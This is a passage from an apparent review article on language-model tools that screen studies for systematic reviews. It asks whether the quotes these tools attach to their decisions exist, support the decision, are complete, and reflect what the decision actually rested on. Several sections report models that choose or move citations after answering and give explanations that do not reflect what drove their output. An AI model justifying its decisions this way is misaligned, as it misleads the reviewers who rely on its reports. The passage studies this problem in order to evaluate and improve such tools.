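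The judges also had to highlight the text on the page that explained the change. In 72% of the downward revisions they couldn't, usually (76%) because the page lacked one of the search terms. More than half of the overestimates were therefore due to a missing search term. The equivalent error in screening would be keeping an ineligible paper because its best passage looks promising. Kazai and colleagues recommend telling people which search terms are missing. A screening tool could similarly report that it found no passage for a criterion and show the nearest ones it had rejected, which might have included the falls diary.

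The strongest evidence for excerpts comes from Zhang's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Increasing the Efficiency of High-Recall Information Retrieval*. Fifty people searched for news articles on set topics, with an hour for each topic. The software repeatedly showed them one paragraph from the article it ranked as most likely to be relevant. In one condition they could see only that paragraph, while in another they could also open the full article.

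| | Paragraph only | Full article available |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per judgement | 22.7 seconds | 56.8 seconds |
| Relevant articles found in an hour | 42.3 | 26.5 |
| Share of all relevant articles found | 27% | 20% |
| Share of kept articles that were relevant | 45% | 50% |

People who could open the full article did so for 73% of their judgements, which slowed them down so much that they found fewer relevant articles. The lower precision with paragraphs seems to result from people getting further down the list, where relevant articles were rarer. Over the same number of kept articles, precision was almost identical (52% and 53%).

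This result doesn't transfer well to full-text screening. Zhang's participants had more articles than they could read in an hour, so they could find more relevant ones just by reading faster. A review team has to decide on every paper in a fixed set, so reading faster doesn't turn up more studies, and the review loses any eligible paper that someone rejects after reading a poor excerpt. Zhang's participants also had to count an article as relevant if any part of it was, so one relevant paragraph was enough. An eligible study has to meet every criterion, and the evidence for one of them may be in a paragraph that the software never showed.

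## Verbatim quotes attached to AI screening decisions

Unlike the Ottawa system, some tools give the language model the whole record and have it select the supporting quote. This selection determines which evidence the reviewer sees.

### ReviewPilot and Elicit

*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles a review from the search to the table of extracted data. At the abstract stage, a model reads each title and abstract and rates the record on five levels, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". Only the two "exclude" ratings remove a record, so uncertain ones go on to full-text screening. The model is instructed to give a one-sentence reason, the rule that decided the case and a verbatim excerpt from the title or abstract.

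Software then searches the record for the excerpt. If it can't find the words, it flags the exclusion for a person to check, but the record stays excluded unless someone opens it and reverses the decision. Reversing the exclusion takes more effort than leaving it, because the researcher has to select a rule and write a reason.

The role of quotes in ReviewPilot's published screening results is unclear. Xue and colleagues describe a prompt that requests an excerpt, and a screenshot shows one next to a decision. But the screening prompt they print in full requests only a reason, a rating and a yes-or-no answer.

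Elicit announced in May 2026 that its systematic review product gives exclusion reasons and supporting quotes for every screening decision. In Elicit, a paper that fails any one criterion is out, and reviewers can click on a paper to see the answer and quote for each criterion. Elicit tells users that they can verify decisions this way without reading the whole paper. (They first have to switch on a setting called "strict criteria".)

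Elicit gives the first strict criterion that a paper failed as the exclusion reason, in the order population, intervention, comparison, outcome. This order is convenient for reporting, but it doesn't reflect how strong the evidence is for each failure. For example, a vitamin D trial that never states where its participants live could fail the hypothetical falls review on both population and intervention. Elicit would list it under population, where there is nothing to quote, even if one sentence in the paper settled the intervention criterion. A reviewer who disagreed with the listed reason would still have to check the other criteria before putting the paper back.

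Elicit reports 97% sensitivity and 93% specificity for abstract screening, compared with 98% and 69% for pairs of human reviewers. For full-text screening, it reports 99.5% sensitivity and 70% specificity. These are the company's own figures, and its announcement gives no details of the test.

If these figures held for a review of median size, Elicit would miss about one of the 29 eligible studies at the abstract stage and almost none after that. It would finish with about 90 papers, of which about 60 would be ineligible. The reviewer would then mainly need to remove false inclusions, which are the errors that quotes are best suited to exposing.

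### Existing, supporting and complete quotes

Suppose a tool rejects the full paper of the falls trial on the grounds that the trial did not record falls. The quote it displays can fail in several ways:

| Failure | Quote on the screen | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't exist | "The trial did not record falls." | These words appear nowhere in the paper |
| It exists but doesn't support the verdict | "The primary outcome was walking speed at 12 weeks." | A trial can have other outcomes |
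| It supports the verdict but omits contrary text | "Falls were not an outcome in the original protocol." | The next sentence is "We added them before recruitment began." |

A text search catches only the invented quote. The other two are verbatim, so they pass.

McGinness, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Highlighting Case Studies in LLM Literature Review of Interdisciplinary System Science*, found that exact matching failed as a way to check that quotes existed, because of trivial differences in special characters. They switched to a similarity score and inspected cases by hand when the average score was below 90%. With this method, they found error rates in copying quotes of 2% for GPT-4 Turbo and 5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

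A similarity score allows for odd characters, but also for some serious errors. For example, deleting "not" from the invented sentence "Falls were not among the outcomes that we recorded during the year after the class" reverses its meaning, but the two versions are still more than 95% alike. A safer method is to remove differences in spacing and formatting, then require an exact match.

Models also join separate excerpts into one quote and leave out the text between them. *GRACE* (2026), which presents a set of questions about Canadian law, reports that a model called Nemotron often did this, typically joining the opening words of a legal provision to the one subparagraph that applied. This is a legitimate way to quote a statute, so the researchers put such quotes in their own category, "assembled", and accepted them if every piece was verbatim.

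In screening, the same practice could seriously mislead reviewers. Suppose the falls paper contains this passage: "We recorded walking speed at 12 weeks and falls over one year. We measured no other outcomes." A tool could display "We recorded walking speed … We measured no other outcomes." Both pieces are verbatim, but together they falsely imply that the study did not measure falls.

Current models are much better at quoting a source verbatim than at choosing quotes that support their claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 invented clinical questions from four medical guidelines and attach a verbatim quote to each claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. The researchers used another language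 model, which they had checked against human judgements, to decide whether the quotes were sufficient.

Most of the inadequate quotes supported part of the claim. If a claim gave a drug, a dose and a patient group, for example, the quote might cover only the drug and the dose. The evidence was usually in the guideline sections, but the model had quoted too little of it. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same sections for better quotes, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

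This makes a weak quote hard for a reviewer to interpret. If most weak quotes accompany correct verdicts, a reviewer who overturns every poorly supported decision will overturn many correct ones. A reviewer who gets used to weak quotes will stop treating them as a warning. Eligibility also depends on several criteria, so a single quote for a whole verdict would probably give too little support as often as the quotes in this experiment did. Elicit's approach of one quote per criterion is better in this respect.

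The experiment didn't test completeness. The judging model saw only the question, the claim and the quotes, so it couldn't detect a contrary sentence next to the quoted one. A person or a second model has to read the surrounding text to find it. Showing the quote in place, with a few sentences on either side, would immediately expose the problem in the invented protocol example, but it wouldn't help if the contrary sentence were ten pages away.

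### Why exclusions are harder to support

A reviewer can confirm that a trial recorded falls by reading one quoted sentence about its falls diary. But if a trial didn't record falls, the paper may not say so, which leaves the AI with no sentence to quote.

A screening decision is hard to support with a quote when it requires proving a negative, which exclusions do more often than inclusions. Some exclusions need only a single disqualifying fact, such as "All participants lived in nursing homes", whereas an inclusion needs evidence on every criterion. That evidence can include proof of a negative. If the falls review excluded trials that enrolled people with dementia, a tool would have to show that a trial had enrolled none before including it.

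*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, the review of software for analysing student comments, used two models to judge full papers and required them to return verbatim evidence for each decision. It compares their answers with one researcher's on 53 papers, of which 38 were eligible. The models agreed with each other on 51 papers and both wrongly excluded the same four. Requiring evidence evidently didn't prevent these errors.

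The sample is too small to prove that false exclusions are more common than false inclusions. The two models agreed on only 14 ineligible papers. Even if they wrongly included ineligible papers as often as they wrongly excluded eligible ones, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no false inclusions among those 14.

The same review shows why it matters how a missing quote is treated. When the models disagreed about data in the included papers, a third model decided, and a "yes" counted only if it came with a copied excerpt. Of the 1,545 disputed labels, 347 became "no" because the excerpt was missing. This rule is a sensible precaution against invented findings, but in screening it would mark a criterion as failed, and so exclude the paper, whenever the model failed to copy a sentence.

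A cautious screening tool would do the reverse and keep any paper for which it couldn't quote a disqualifying fact. This would add a lot of reading at the abstract stage, where about 92% of records fail, many without stating such a fact. ReviewPilot's rule is a compromise that saves this reading time but relies on people to check the flags.

### Showing that something is missing

A tool has three main options when it wants to support the claim that a paper fails a criterion:

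| Display | Invented example | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| A contradicting fact | "All participants were aged 18 to 40." | Whether the quote exists, and whether it applies to the whole study |
| A statement that the tool found nothing | "No falls outcome found." | Nothing, without searching the paper |
| The passages searched | "Searched all 14 pages and 3 tables. Closest passages: …" | Whether the search covered the right text, and whether a near miss is actually a match |

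When a contradicting fact is available, it is the best of these to quote. The reviewer still has to check that the sentence describes this study and not a pilot or earlier trial that the paper cites.

Simply stating that the tool found nothing is at least honest. It makes clear that any checking still has to be done, and it doesn't distract the reviewer with a quote about walking speed. The statement is more useful if it includes what the tool read, because finding nothing in an abstract means much less than finding nothing in the full paper.

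Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, set out the logic precisely. If the evidence contains no support for a fact, the answer "no" is justified only when

the text the question is about ⊆ the text the evidence completely covers

The symbol means "is contained in". Otherwise the right answer is "unknown". They give the example of a question about whether any paper in any track of a conference had a certain phrase in its title. A complete index of the main track doesn't justify a "no", because the question also covered the other tracks.

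Abstracts omit details by design, so if an abstract doesn't mention falls, the answer to "did this trial record falls?" should be "unknown". Six chunks selected from the paper don't justify a "no" either. The full paper comes much closer to justifying one, though the falls data may be in a supplement or a companion paper.

Models do not reliably distinguish complete evidence from partial evidence. Min and colleagues tested three families of models on 2,500 pairs of invented cases. The two cases in each pair had the same question and facts, and differed only in how complete the evidence was. The models often recognised complete evidence, but tended to treat partial evidence as complete when the text only implied that it was partial. Changing the prompt mostly replaced unjustified "no" answers with unjustified "unknown" answers. The same weakness appeared with real conference proceedings and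 drug labels, although its size varied with the model, prompt and source.

ReviewPilot's instructions require the model to base an exclusion on what the study is, never on what its abstract leaves out. But when an abstract doesn't mention a required result, the model must consider whether that kind of study normally produces it. If it doesn't, the model rates the study "probably exclude".

An experienced reviewer would reason this way too, but a quote can't support the inference. In the falls example, the decision would depend on whether trials of balance classes usually record falls, and no sentence in the abstract can confirm a claim about other trials. The reviewer might see an accurate quote about walking speed when the real reason for the exclusion was a guess about how such trials usually work.

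When a tool excludes a paper for not mentioning something the criteria require, listing the passages searched is the most informative option. A reviewer would need under two minutes to read five 80-word passages that nearly met the criterion, compared with about seven minutes for the whole paper. The list could also reveal that the tool never read the tables. However, it would still omit any relevant passages the search missed.

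Neither ReviewPilot nor Elicit describes what users see when a screening decision rests on something the paper never mentions, although Elicit promises, in its guide to systematic reviews, to show the quote behind every decision.

### What ReviewPilot's results measure

Xue and colleagues tested ReviewPilot's data extraction on 178 papers about infectious diseases, using five items such as the type of model and whether the code was available. For each item, they checked whether the answer completely matched the experts' answer and whether the software could find at least one of its excerpts in the paper. ReviewPilot passed both checks in 70% to 71% of cases, depending on the language model.

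A simpler, single-prompt system reached 53% to 56%. Its answers were nearly as good by the study's main accuracy measure, so ReviewPilot's advantage probably comes largely from more of its excerpts being found. ReviewPilot's instructions require each excerpt to be one continuous passage, without ellipses or merged sentences, which makes a match more likely.

The software marks an item "verified" if it finds the excerpt in the paper. Xue and colleagues warn that this shows only that the text is present, not that it supports the answer, but a busy reviewer could easily assume "verified" means both. When the researchers inspected a sample of biomedical papers, they removed several labels that were based on incidental mentions. In one type of error, the model had recorded patient communication as a study's task when it was not part of the actual task.

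The 70% figure also illustrates the problem of requiring a quote when the answer depends on something the paper doesn't mention. If a paper never mentions code, the correct answer to "is the code available?" is "no", and there is nothing to quote. The model fails the test if it leaves the excerpt blank but passes if it quotes something irrelevant.

For abstract screening, the study reports averages over eligible and ineligible records, on which ReviewPilot beat two alternatives: the single prompt and AgentSLR, an earlier automated workflow for epidemiology. It doesn't report sensitivity, but this can be calculated from the averages and the share of records each system kept:

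| Model | ReviewPilot | AgentSLR | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91% | 96% | 97% |

These are percentages of the 854 records that experts had kept at the abstract stage. ReviewPilot sent fewer records to full-text screening than the other systems, but with every model it also wrongly rejected more. It wrongly rejected about 77 to 109 records, or one in every 40 to 50 it rejected. The averages don't show this because they weight rejecting ineligible records and keeping eligible ones equally.

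Xue and colleagues also ran ReviewPilot on two complete reviews of research on language models, one in biomedicine and one in human–computer interaction. They inspected 22 screening decisions in each review, including flagged ones, and reversed four exclusions in the biomedical review and three in the other.

The researchers looked at the decisions and changed some, which is encouraging, but these reversals don't measure the effect of showing quotes because there was no comparison with reviewers who saw the same decisions without them. The researchers also saw the reason, rule and rating, and the flags directed them to exclusions that had no valid quote, so a reversal could be due to a missing quote instead of a displayed one.

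The number of errors the researchers missed is also unknown, because 22 inspections were too few to estimate how many remained among the biomedical review's 1,014 initial exclusions. If ReviewPilot made false exclusions at the same rate as in the epidemiology test, there would have been about 20 to 27. The researchers reversed four. This estimate is only a rough guess because the two reviews had different criteria.

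The four studies whose biomedical exclusions were reversed all tested language models on medical exams. The review covered applications in "biomedical research or clinical care", and it isn't obvious whether an exam counts. A verbatim sentence about the exam would show the reviewer what the study did, but the decision depends on how the criterion is interpreted.

### Whether asking for quotes changes accuracy

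Requesting a quote gives the model an extra task, which could make its verdicts better or worse. It might base its verdict more closely on the text, or it might choose whichever verdict is easiest to support with a quote.

McGinness and colleagues made the most relevant comparison, using GPT-4 Turbo to extract findings from 12 papers on responses to crises. When the model had to find quotes before answering, an expert judged 69% of its answers correct, compared with 72% when it answered directly. The researchers see a trade-off between accuracy and trustworthiness, but a gap of three percentage points in such a small study could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo is also long out of date.

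*OmniTrace* (2026) reports a much larger drop in accuracy on a different task, answering questions about videos. Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles text, sound and video, answered 72.3% of the questions correctly in normal use and 55.3% when it had to cite a source after each sentence. It gave a valid citation in only 31% of its video answers, compared with 82% for documents. Pointing to a moment in a video is probably harder for such a model than copying a sentence. The drop is therefore not an estimate of what would happen with abstracts, but it is a reason to test a screening tool with and without required quotes.

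Studies of training provide indirect evidence about reasons, as opposed to quotes. Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, trained three versions of the same model to screen abstracts about methods for determining causes of death. They tested each on 1,000 records, 166 of them eligible:

| Training material | Eligible studies missed | False inclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 15 | 106 |
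| Verdicts with another model's reasoning | 6 | 325 |
| Verdicts with reasoning and expert corrections | 6 | 119 |

Reasoning helped the model keep eligible studies, but without the experts' corrections the model also included three times as many ineligible ones. Each version was trained only once, so the difference of nine missed studies is weak evidence at best.

The source of the reasons seems to matter. Agarwal and colleagues also tried giving a model the correct verdict and having it write a matching reason, much as the LEADS team did, and screening performance fell. They describe a similar result with Bio-SIEVE, an earlier screening model, which got worse when trained on the exclusion reasons that Cochrane reviewers had recorded, partly because some of those reasons relied on details in the full paper that weren't in the abstract. The same problem arises whenever a model has to justify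 exclusions from abstracts alone.

None of these studies compared a current model's screening decisions with and without a request for a quote. A review team could easily test this on a few hundred records that people had already screened. If the request reduced accuracy, the tool could get the decision first and ask for a quote in a separate step. This would keep the request from affecting the decision, but a quote the model found afterwards couldn't have influenced that decision.

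## Whether the displayed passage is what the decision rested on

If a tool's answer depends on one sentence, a second run on the same paper should usually produce the same answer and the same sentence. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, repeated Elicit's data extraction on the same papers. The answers mostly stayed the same, but the quotes often changed.

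### Same answers, different quotes

The researchers used seven of their own published reviews, on topics such as pesticides in zebrafish and the eyespots that deter predators. For each review they chose ten questions, such as which species a study used or whether the paper had a conflict-of-interest statement. They reworded each question until Elicit answered it correctly for at least seven of eight practice papers, and replaced any question that still failed after five rounds. One researcher then ran the final questions on eight new papers per review, and co-authors repeated the run from their own Elicit accounts. After dropping three questions that had been set up incorrectly, they had 536 pairs of answers.

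In May 2025, before the team had analysed the results, Elicit switched all accounts to its "high accuracy" algorithm, so the team ran everything a third time and compared the results with those from the first run.

| Of 536 pairs | Different account | After the change of algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Same value | 476 | 412 |
| Same quote | 200 | 51 |
| Different quote | 248 | 412 |
| Quote missing from one or both runs | 88 | 73 |
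| Same stated reason | 158 | 0 |

Lagisz and colleagues report that 90% of values, 46% of quotes and 30% of reasons matched between accounts. After the algorithm changed, they report matches for 77% of values, 10% of quotes and 0% of reasons. The 46% appears to be an error, because it is the share of quotes that differed. The 200 matching quotes are 37% of all pairs, or 45% of the pairs in which both runs gave a quote.

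The study gives no rule for when two quotes match. It describes the reasons from the third run as having no textual overlap with the earlier ones, which suggests that the researchers compared wording. By that standard, a quote that began one sentence earlier might count as different. The same quotes in a new order might too, since Elicit can return many quotes for one answer and sorts them by relevance. Differently worded reasons can also mean the same thing, so the 0% may show only that the new algorithm worded its reasons differently.

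Changes in the values explain only some of the changes in the quotes. Between accounts, 60 values failed to match, so at least 188 quotes changed while the value stayed the same. After the algorithm changed, at least 288 did. Nobody ran the same account twice under the same algorithm, so the differences between accounts may just be ordinary variation between runs of a language model.

Elicit gave no quote for 72 answers in the first run, but for only two with the new algorithm. The drop is not necessarily an improvement, because many of the questions were about whether a paper contained a certain statement, and a correct "no" usually has no quote. It could still be one, especially as Elicit had also started reading tables for all users.

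Accuracy did not improve either. It was 86.6% in the first run and 82.1% with the new algorithm, although Elicit's help page *High Accuracy Columns* puts the error rate at half that of the regular mode. The comparison is a little unfair to the new algorithm because the researchers had worded and selected their questions using the old one.

### Two explanations for the changing quotes

Elicit may generate an answer first and look for a quote afterwards, in which case the quote could differ each time. A more favourable explanation is that papers repeat information. The invented falls trial might report its 212 participants in the abstract, the methods section and a table, and Elicit could base its answer on all three but display a different one each time.

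The data can't distinguish these explanations because both predict the same pattern. Under both, the quotes can vary if a paper states a fact in several places, and should agree if it states the fact once, since a search run after the answer would also find the only suitable sentence. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the tool based its decision on the quote. A program that guessed its answers and then always retrieved the sentence most similar to the question would give the same quote every time.

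The researchers' data are public, so anyone could check how many of the changed quotes support the answer. The check would be useful, but it wouldn't show which text the answer depended on.

Elicit has made two kinds of claim about its quotes. In its announcement about screening, it promises a passage that "supports the answer", which a reviewer can check by reading the passage. In an email to users about data extraction, it promises an explanation of "how Elicit used the quotes to get the answer", which a reviewer can't confirm by reading.

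### Changing the passage and running the tool again

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. It is faithful only if the source also helped cause the statement. A model given a document that names Berlin as the capital of Germany may cite it whether the model took the answer from there or already knew it, and the output looks identical in both cases.

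Their definition counts a citation as faithful only if it is also correct. In screening, separating the two is more useful because a passage can influence a verdict without justifying it. For example, the sentence about walking speed may be what made the tool reject the falls trial, even if it doesn't justify the rejection.

To find out, a researcher can change the passage and run the tool again. Suppose two tools exclude the falls trial, and both quote "The primary outcome was walking speed at 12 weeks." Tool A treats the primary outcome as the only one. Tool B considers every outcome but doesn't understand that a diary of falls is a record of falls, and it picks its quote after deciding. The researcher runs each tool 20 times on five versions of the abstract, with these invented results:

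| Version of the abstract | Tool A excludes | Tool B excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Quoted sentence deleted | 3 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Closing sentence about mobility deleted instead | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Quoted sentence reworded with the same meaning | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Diary sentence changed to "We also counted falls for one year" | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Deleting the quote reverses most of Tool A's verdicts but hardly affects Tool B's, so only Tool A's quotes show what its verdicts rested on. The next two rows are controls, which show that Tool A's verdicts didn't change merely because the abstract was shorter or differently worded. The last row shows what Tool B had misinterpreted.

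Repetition is necessary because verdicts can change between identical runs. In the study by Figalová and colleagues, two such runs disagreed on about one record in twelve.

The control deletion should be about as long as the quote. Saha and colleagues found that one of their models, when asked to mark relevant text, marked more than half of the document in 81% of cases on one dataset. Deleting half a paper could change the verdict whatever the tool had relied on. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) shows how to control for this in question answering. Deleting the passage that contained the answer lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 77.6 percentage points. Deleting another passage of similar length instead left that share 81.4 points higher than deleting the right one. (The researchers had chosen 64 cases in which the passage had mattered before, so these figures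 don't show how often models depend on such passages.)

A verdict that stays the same after the deletion is harder to interpret. The falls abstract still reports that the class group "walked faster at 12 weeks", which might be enough for Tool A to identify walking as the outcome. A faithful quote would then look unfaithful unless the researcher deleted both sentences. A paper might also fail a second criterion, which could leave the overall verdict unchanged, so testing the verdict on each criterion separately is better. If the trial is well known, the verdict may also rest on details from the model's training data.

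Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that an edit as small as removing a comma can change a model's output, and that unnatural text can make it refuse to answer. They consider tests of this kind unsuitable for language models' explanations of their own answers. That seems too harsh when the test includes repeated runs and controls, although neither solves the problem of memory.

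It is useful to test changing a passage's meaning as well as deleting it. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tested a question-answering system with both kinds of edit. The system correctly kept its answer for 92% of paraphrases, but it responded correctly to only 69% of edits that changed or removed the relevant meaning. In one example, the evidence stated who had founded a museum and where the founder was born. After the birthplace was removed, a comparison system still named the town and cited the sentence about the founding.

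### What such tests have found

No one appears to have published a test like this on screening decisions. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) comes closest. It had two language models read the registered plans of clinical trials, make predictions such as whether a trial would finish or whether it would enrol more people than the typical trial, and quote passages in support.

Shen deleted the passages that language models had quoted to support their predictions and compared the effect on the predictions with the effect of deleting the same number of random passages. Shen also ran the test on a simple statistical model, in which every part of a prediction is tied to a passage. The statistical model's passages were more faithful than the language models' passages.

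Quotes for screening decisions might do better than quotes for predictions of whether a trial will finish. A trial plan may contain no sentence that settles whether the trial will finish, and the models predicted this only a little better than chance. A screening model that excludes a study because all its participants were children can rely on an obvious sentence, the one that gives their ages.

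Wallat and colleagues tested citations by planting text. They had the model Command R+ answer questions from five passages, then copied a short phrase from its answer into a different passage and asked again. When the model had identified that passage as relevant but not cited it the first time, it now cited it in 57% of cases. The researchers interpret this as post-rationalisation, in which the model produces an answer and then attaches whatever source seems to match.

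Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found much lower rates. The citation moved to the doctored passage for 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of claims across four sets of questions. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of its answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

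They also showed why the test needs an unedited control. They took passages that the model had already cited for another claim and planted words in them. The answer cited these passages 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, because the passages had been selected for already being cited. Without the control, the first figure would look alarming. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for a similar condition but had no such control, so their number is hard to interpret.

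A moved citation isn't always meaningfully unfaithful, because a model instructed to answer from the passages could reasonably cite the doctored passage once it contains the words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but didn't check by hand how often it applied.

They also tested three search tools that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so smaller improvements are possible. Similarly, a more accurate screening tool may not have more faithful quotes. Using a larger model may help more than this kind of training, since *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at identifying changes to a text that would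 alter their decisions.

A simpler approach would be to ask the model what it relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can answer that question. They gave eleven leading models trivia questions with a user's suggested answer, then asked the models what they had relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of four attempts without it.

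The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 at telling influential suggestions from the rest, where guessing scores 0.50. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 credited 55%, but also 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

Models can also make the opposite error with passages, which are closer to what a screening tool displays. When an untrained open model received passages that argued for a wrong answer, it reported that they had influenced its answer even when they had not, and it scored 0.66. Zhou and colleagues then trained four small models on the results of their own removal tests, which raised the models' scores for user suggestions to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training can evidently improve self-reports a lot, but a tool that only asks its model for the passage it used will probably get one whether or not that passage affected the decision.

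### Judging the paper and repairing the tool

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether the tool's decision rested on the displayed passage. One view is that the reviewer only has to judge whether the passage supports the decision. Suppose a tool keeps the falls trial and quotes the sentence about the diary. That sentence would be equally good evidence that the trial recorded falls if the tool had picked the trial at random.

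Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating models' explanations as arguments when people make the final decision. Covidence's *Model details*, a help page about the platform's data extraction suggestions, treats quotes similarly, reporting how often they are right when compared with the paper or with data agreed by two reviewers. Precision ranges from 83.5% for the number of people who withdrew from a study to 100% for the first author's name. These figures don't measure whether the model used the quotes, but that matters little to a reviewer filling in a table.

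Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". The two positions are compatible if they apply to different actions. A reviewer deciding whether to include a paper can act on any sound passage, but someone repairing the tool needs to know what its decisions depended on.

Suppose a team finds 15 wrong exclusions, each with a quote about a primary outcome. Telling the tool to count secondary outcomes too would fix the problem in Tool A but not in Tool B, which needs information about how trials record falls. Both tools show the same quotes, so reading them more carefully wouldn't help the team tell which fix is needed. Diagnosis is easier with a tool that selects passages before the model judges them, like the Ottawa system, because the model can't have relied on parts of the paper it never received.

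Faithfulness also matters more to an ordinary reviewer when the tool excludes a paper because something is missing from it. If the tool picks a quote about walking speed after making the decision, the exclusion appears to rest on a sentence the reviewer can check, when it rests on the tool's search of the whole text.

But a faithful passage can also mislead. Tool A's quote is the real reason for its verdict, but it draws attention away from the diary. The quote would help someone who already knew the verdict was wrong find out why, but a reviewer first has to notice the error. No one appears to have tested whether reviewers catch more errors when passages are faithful.

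Making explanations more convincing can even make them less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asking models to work from a rationale brought their explanations closer to human ones, but the changes the models proposed were less likely to alter their decisions. A company that tuned its quotes to please reviewers could also make them less faithful without noticing.

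A review team could accept any sound passage during screening and run deletion tests only on errors it has already found. At 100 runs per abstract, as in the example, testing 15 wrong exclusions would take 1,500 runs and no extra reading of papers. Finding those 15 would be harder, because a convincing quote may have kept reviewers from questioning them.

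## Passages and written explanations in fact-checking and other tasks

Screening tools often show a verdict, a rationale and a passage together, so it is hard to tell which one leads a reviewer to accept a wrong exclusion. Researchers have shown people these elements separately in fact-checking, quiz and puzzle tasks. The researchers knew which of the AI's answers were wrong, so they could count how many errors people caught.

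### Ten paragraphs or one rationale

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to judge the truth of 20 claims each, half of which were false. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The people who wrote the claims had tried to fool readers, and checking each one took at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

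The researchers recruited 16 workers for each of five displays. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. The third saw the claim with a verdict and short rationale that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) generated from those paragraphs, and the fourth saw the verdict, the rationale and the paragraphs. The fifth saw two ChatGPT arguments, one for the claim and one against it. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

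| What workers saw with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages, no verdict | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Verdict and rationale | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Verdict, rationale and passages | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | – |

Workers who saw only ChatGPT's verdict and rationale were about as accurate overall as those who saw only the passages (74% and 73%), and took less than half as long. The harm to their accuracy is visible only on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, where they were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help.

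The group that saw both the passages and the rationale is the closest match to a screening tool that shows its source text. This group detected 43% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 35% for the group that saw only the rationale, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each worker saw only four or five wrong verdicts, or about 70 across the group, so the gain amounts to five or six judgements. The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, but there was no sign that the passages made a wrong rationale more misleading.

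The workers evidently read the passages, since they spent nearly three times as long on each claim. In 64% of the cases where they overruled a wrong verdict, they did so because of something in the passages. Workers who had only the rationale most often overruled a wrong verdict because the rationale contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said that a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried was false, but then confirmed both places.

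Even so, workers with the passages accepted 57% of the wrong verdicts, so they got only 43% of these claims right. Part of the reason is that the claims were hard. People who had the passages but no verdict got only 54% of them right. The 11-point difference suggests that the wrong verdicts also misled some people who would have been right by themselves, although it corresponds to only about eight judgements.

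These passages were quite different from the quotes in a screening tool. They averaged 188 words each, and the search program chose them for their relevance to the claim before ChatGPT reached a verdict, so they could contain evidence against that verdict. In the falls review, the equivalent would be ten paragraphs about what the trial measured, probably including the one about the diary, instead of a single sentence about walking speed.

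Some of ChatGPT's rationales included short quotes, which seem to have worked differently. When Si and colleagues asked workers how they had decided, workers often said that the rationale looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. They said this even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong. The researchers didn't compare rationales with and without quotes, so this only suggests that a selected quote can make a wrong verdict seem more credible.

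Workers who had passages, with or without a rationale, were also more confident in both their right and wrong answers than workers who had only a rationale. A reviewer's confidence after reading a passage is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer has caught the AI's error.

Missing evidence is difficult to judge even with the passages on the screen. One of the claims was that the Bee Gees had gone on tour eleven times. ChatGPT listed nine tours and correctly concluded that the evidence didn't support the claim. One worker, who also had the passages, reported finding a couple of tours and nothing about eleven, but judged the claim to be true. The worker had noticed the gap but didn't know what to make of it. The same could happen to a reviewer who sees six passages about walking speed and none about falls.

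The arguments for and against raised error detection from 35% to 56%, but people also rejected more correct answers. A screening tool could similarly present the best case for keeping a paper beside the best case for excluding it. Suppose reviewers checked every exclusion this way in a median review, where the tool excludes 2,700 records, three of them wrongly. If the changes in the table applied, they would send about 380 more ineligible papers to full-text reading, which would take about 44 hours, and save less than one extra eligible study. Presenting both cases makes more sense for borderline records, where the tool is wrong more often.

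### Links to sources

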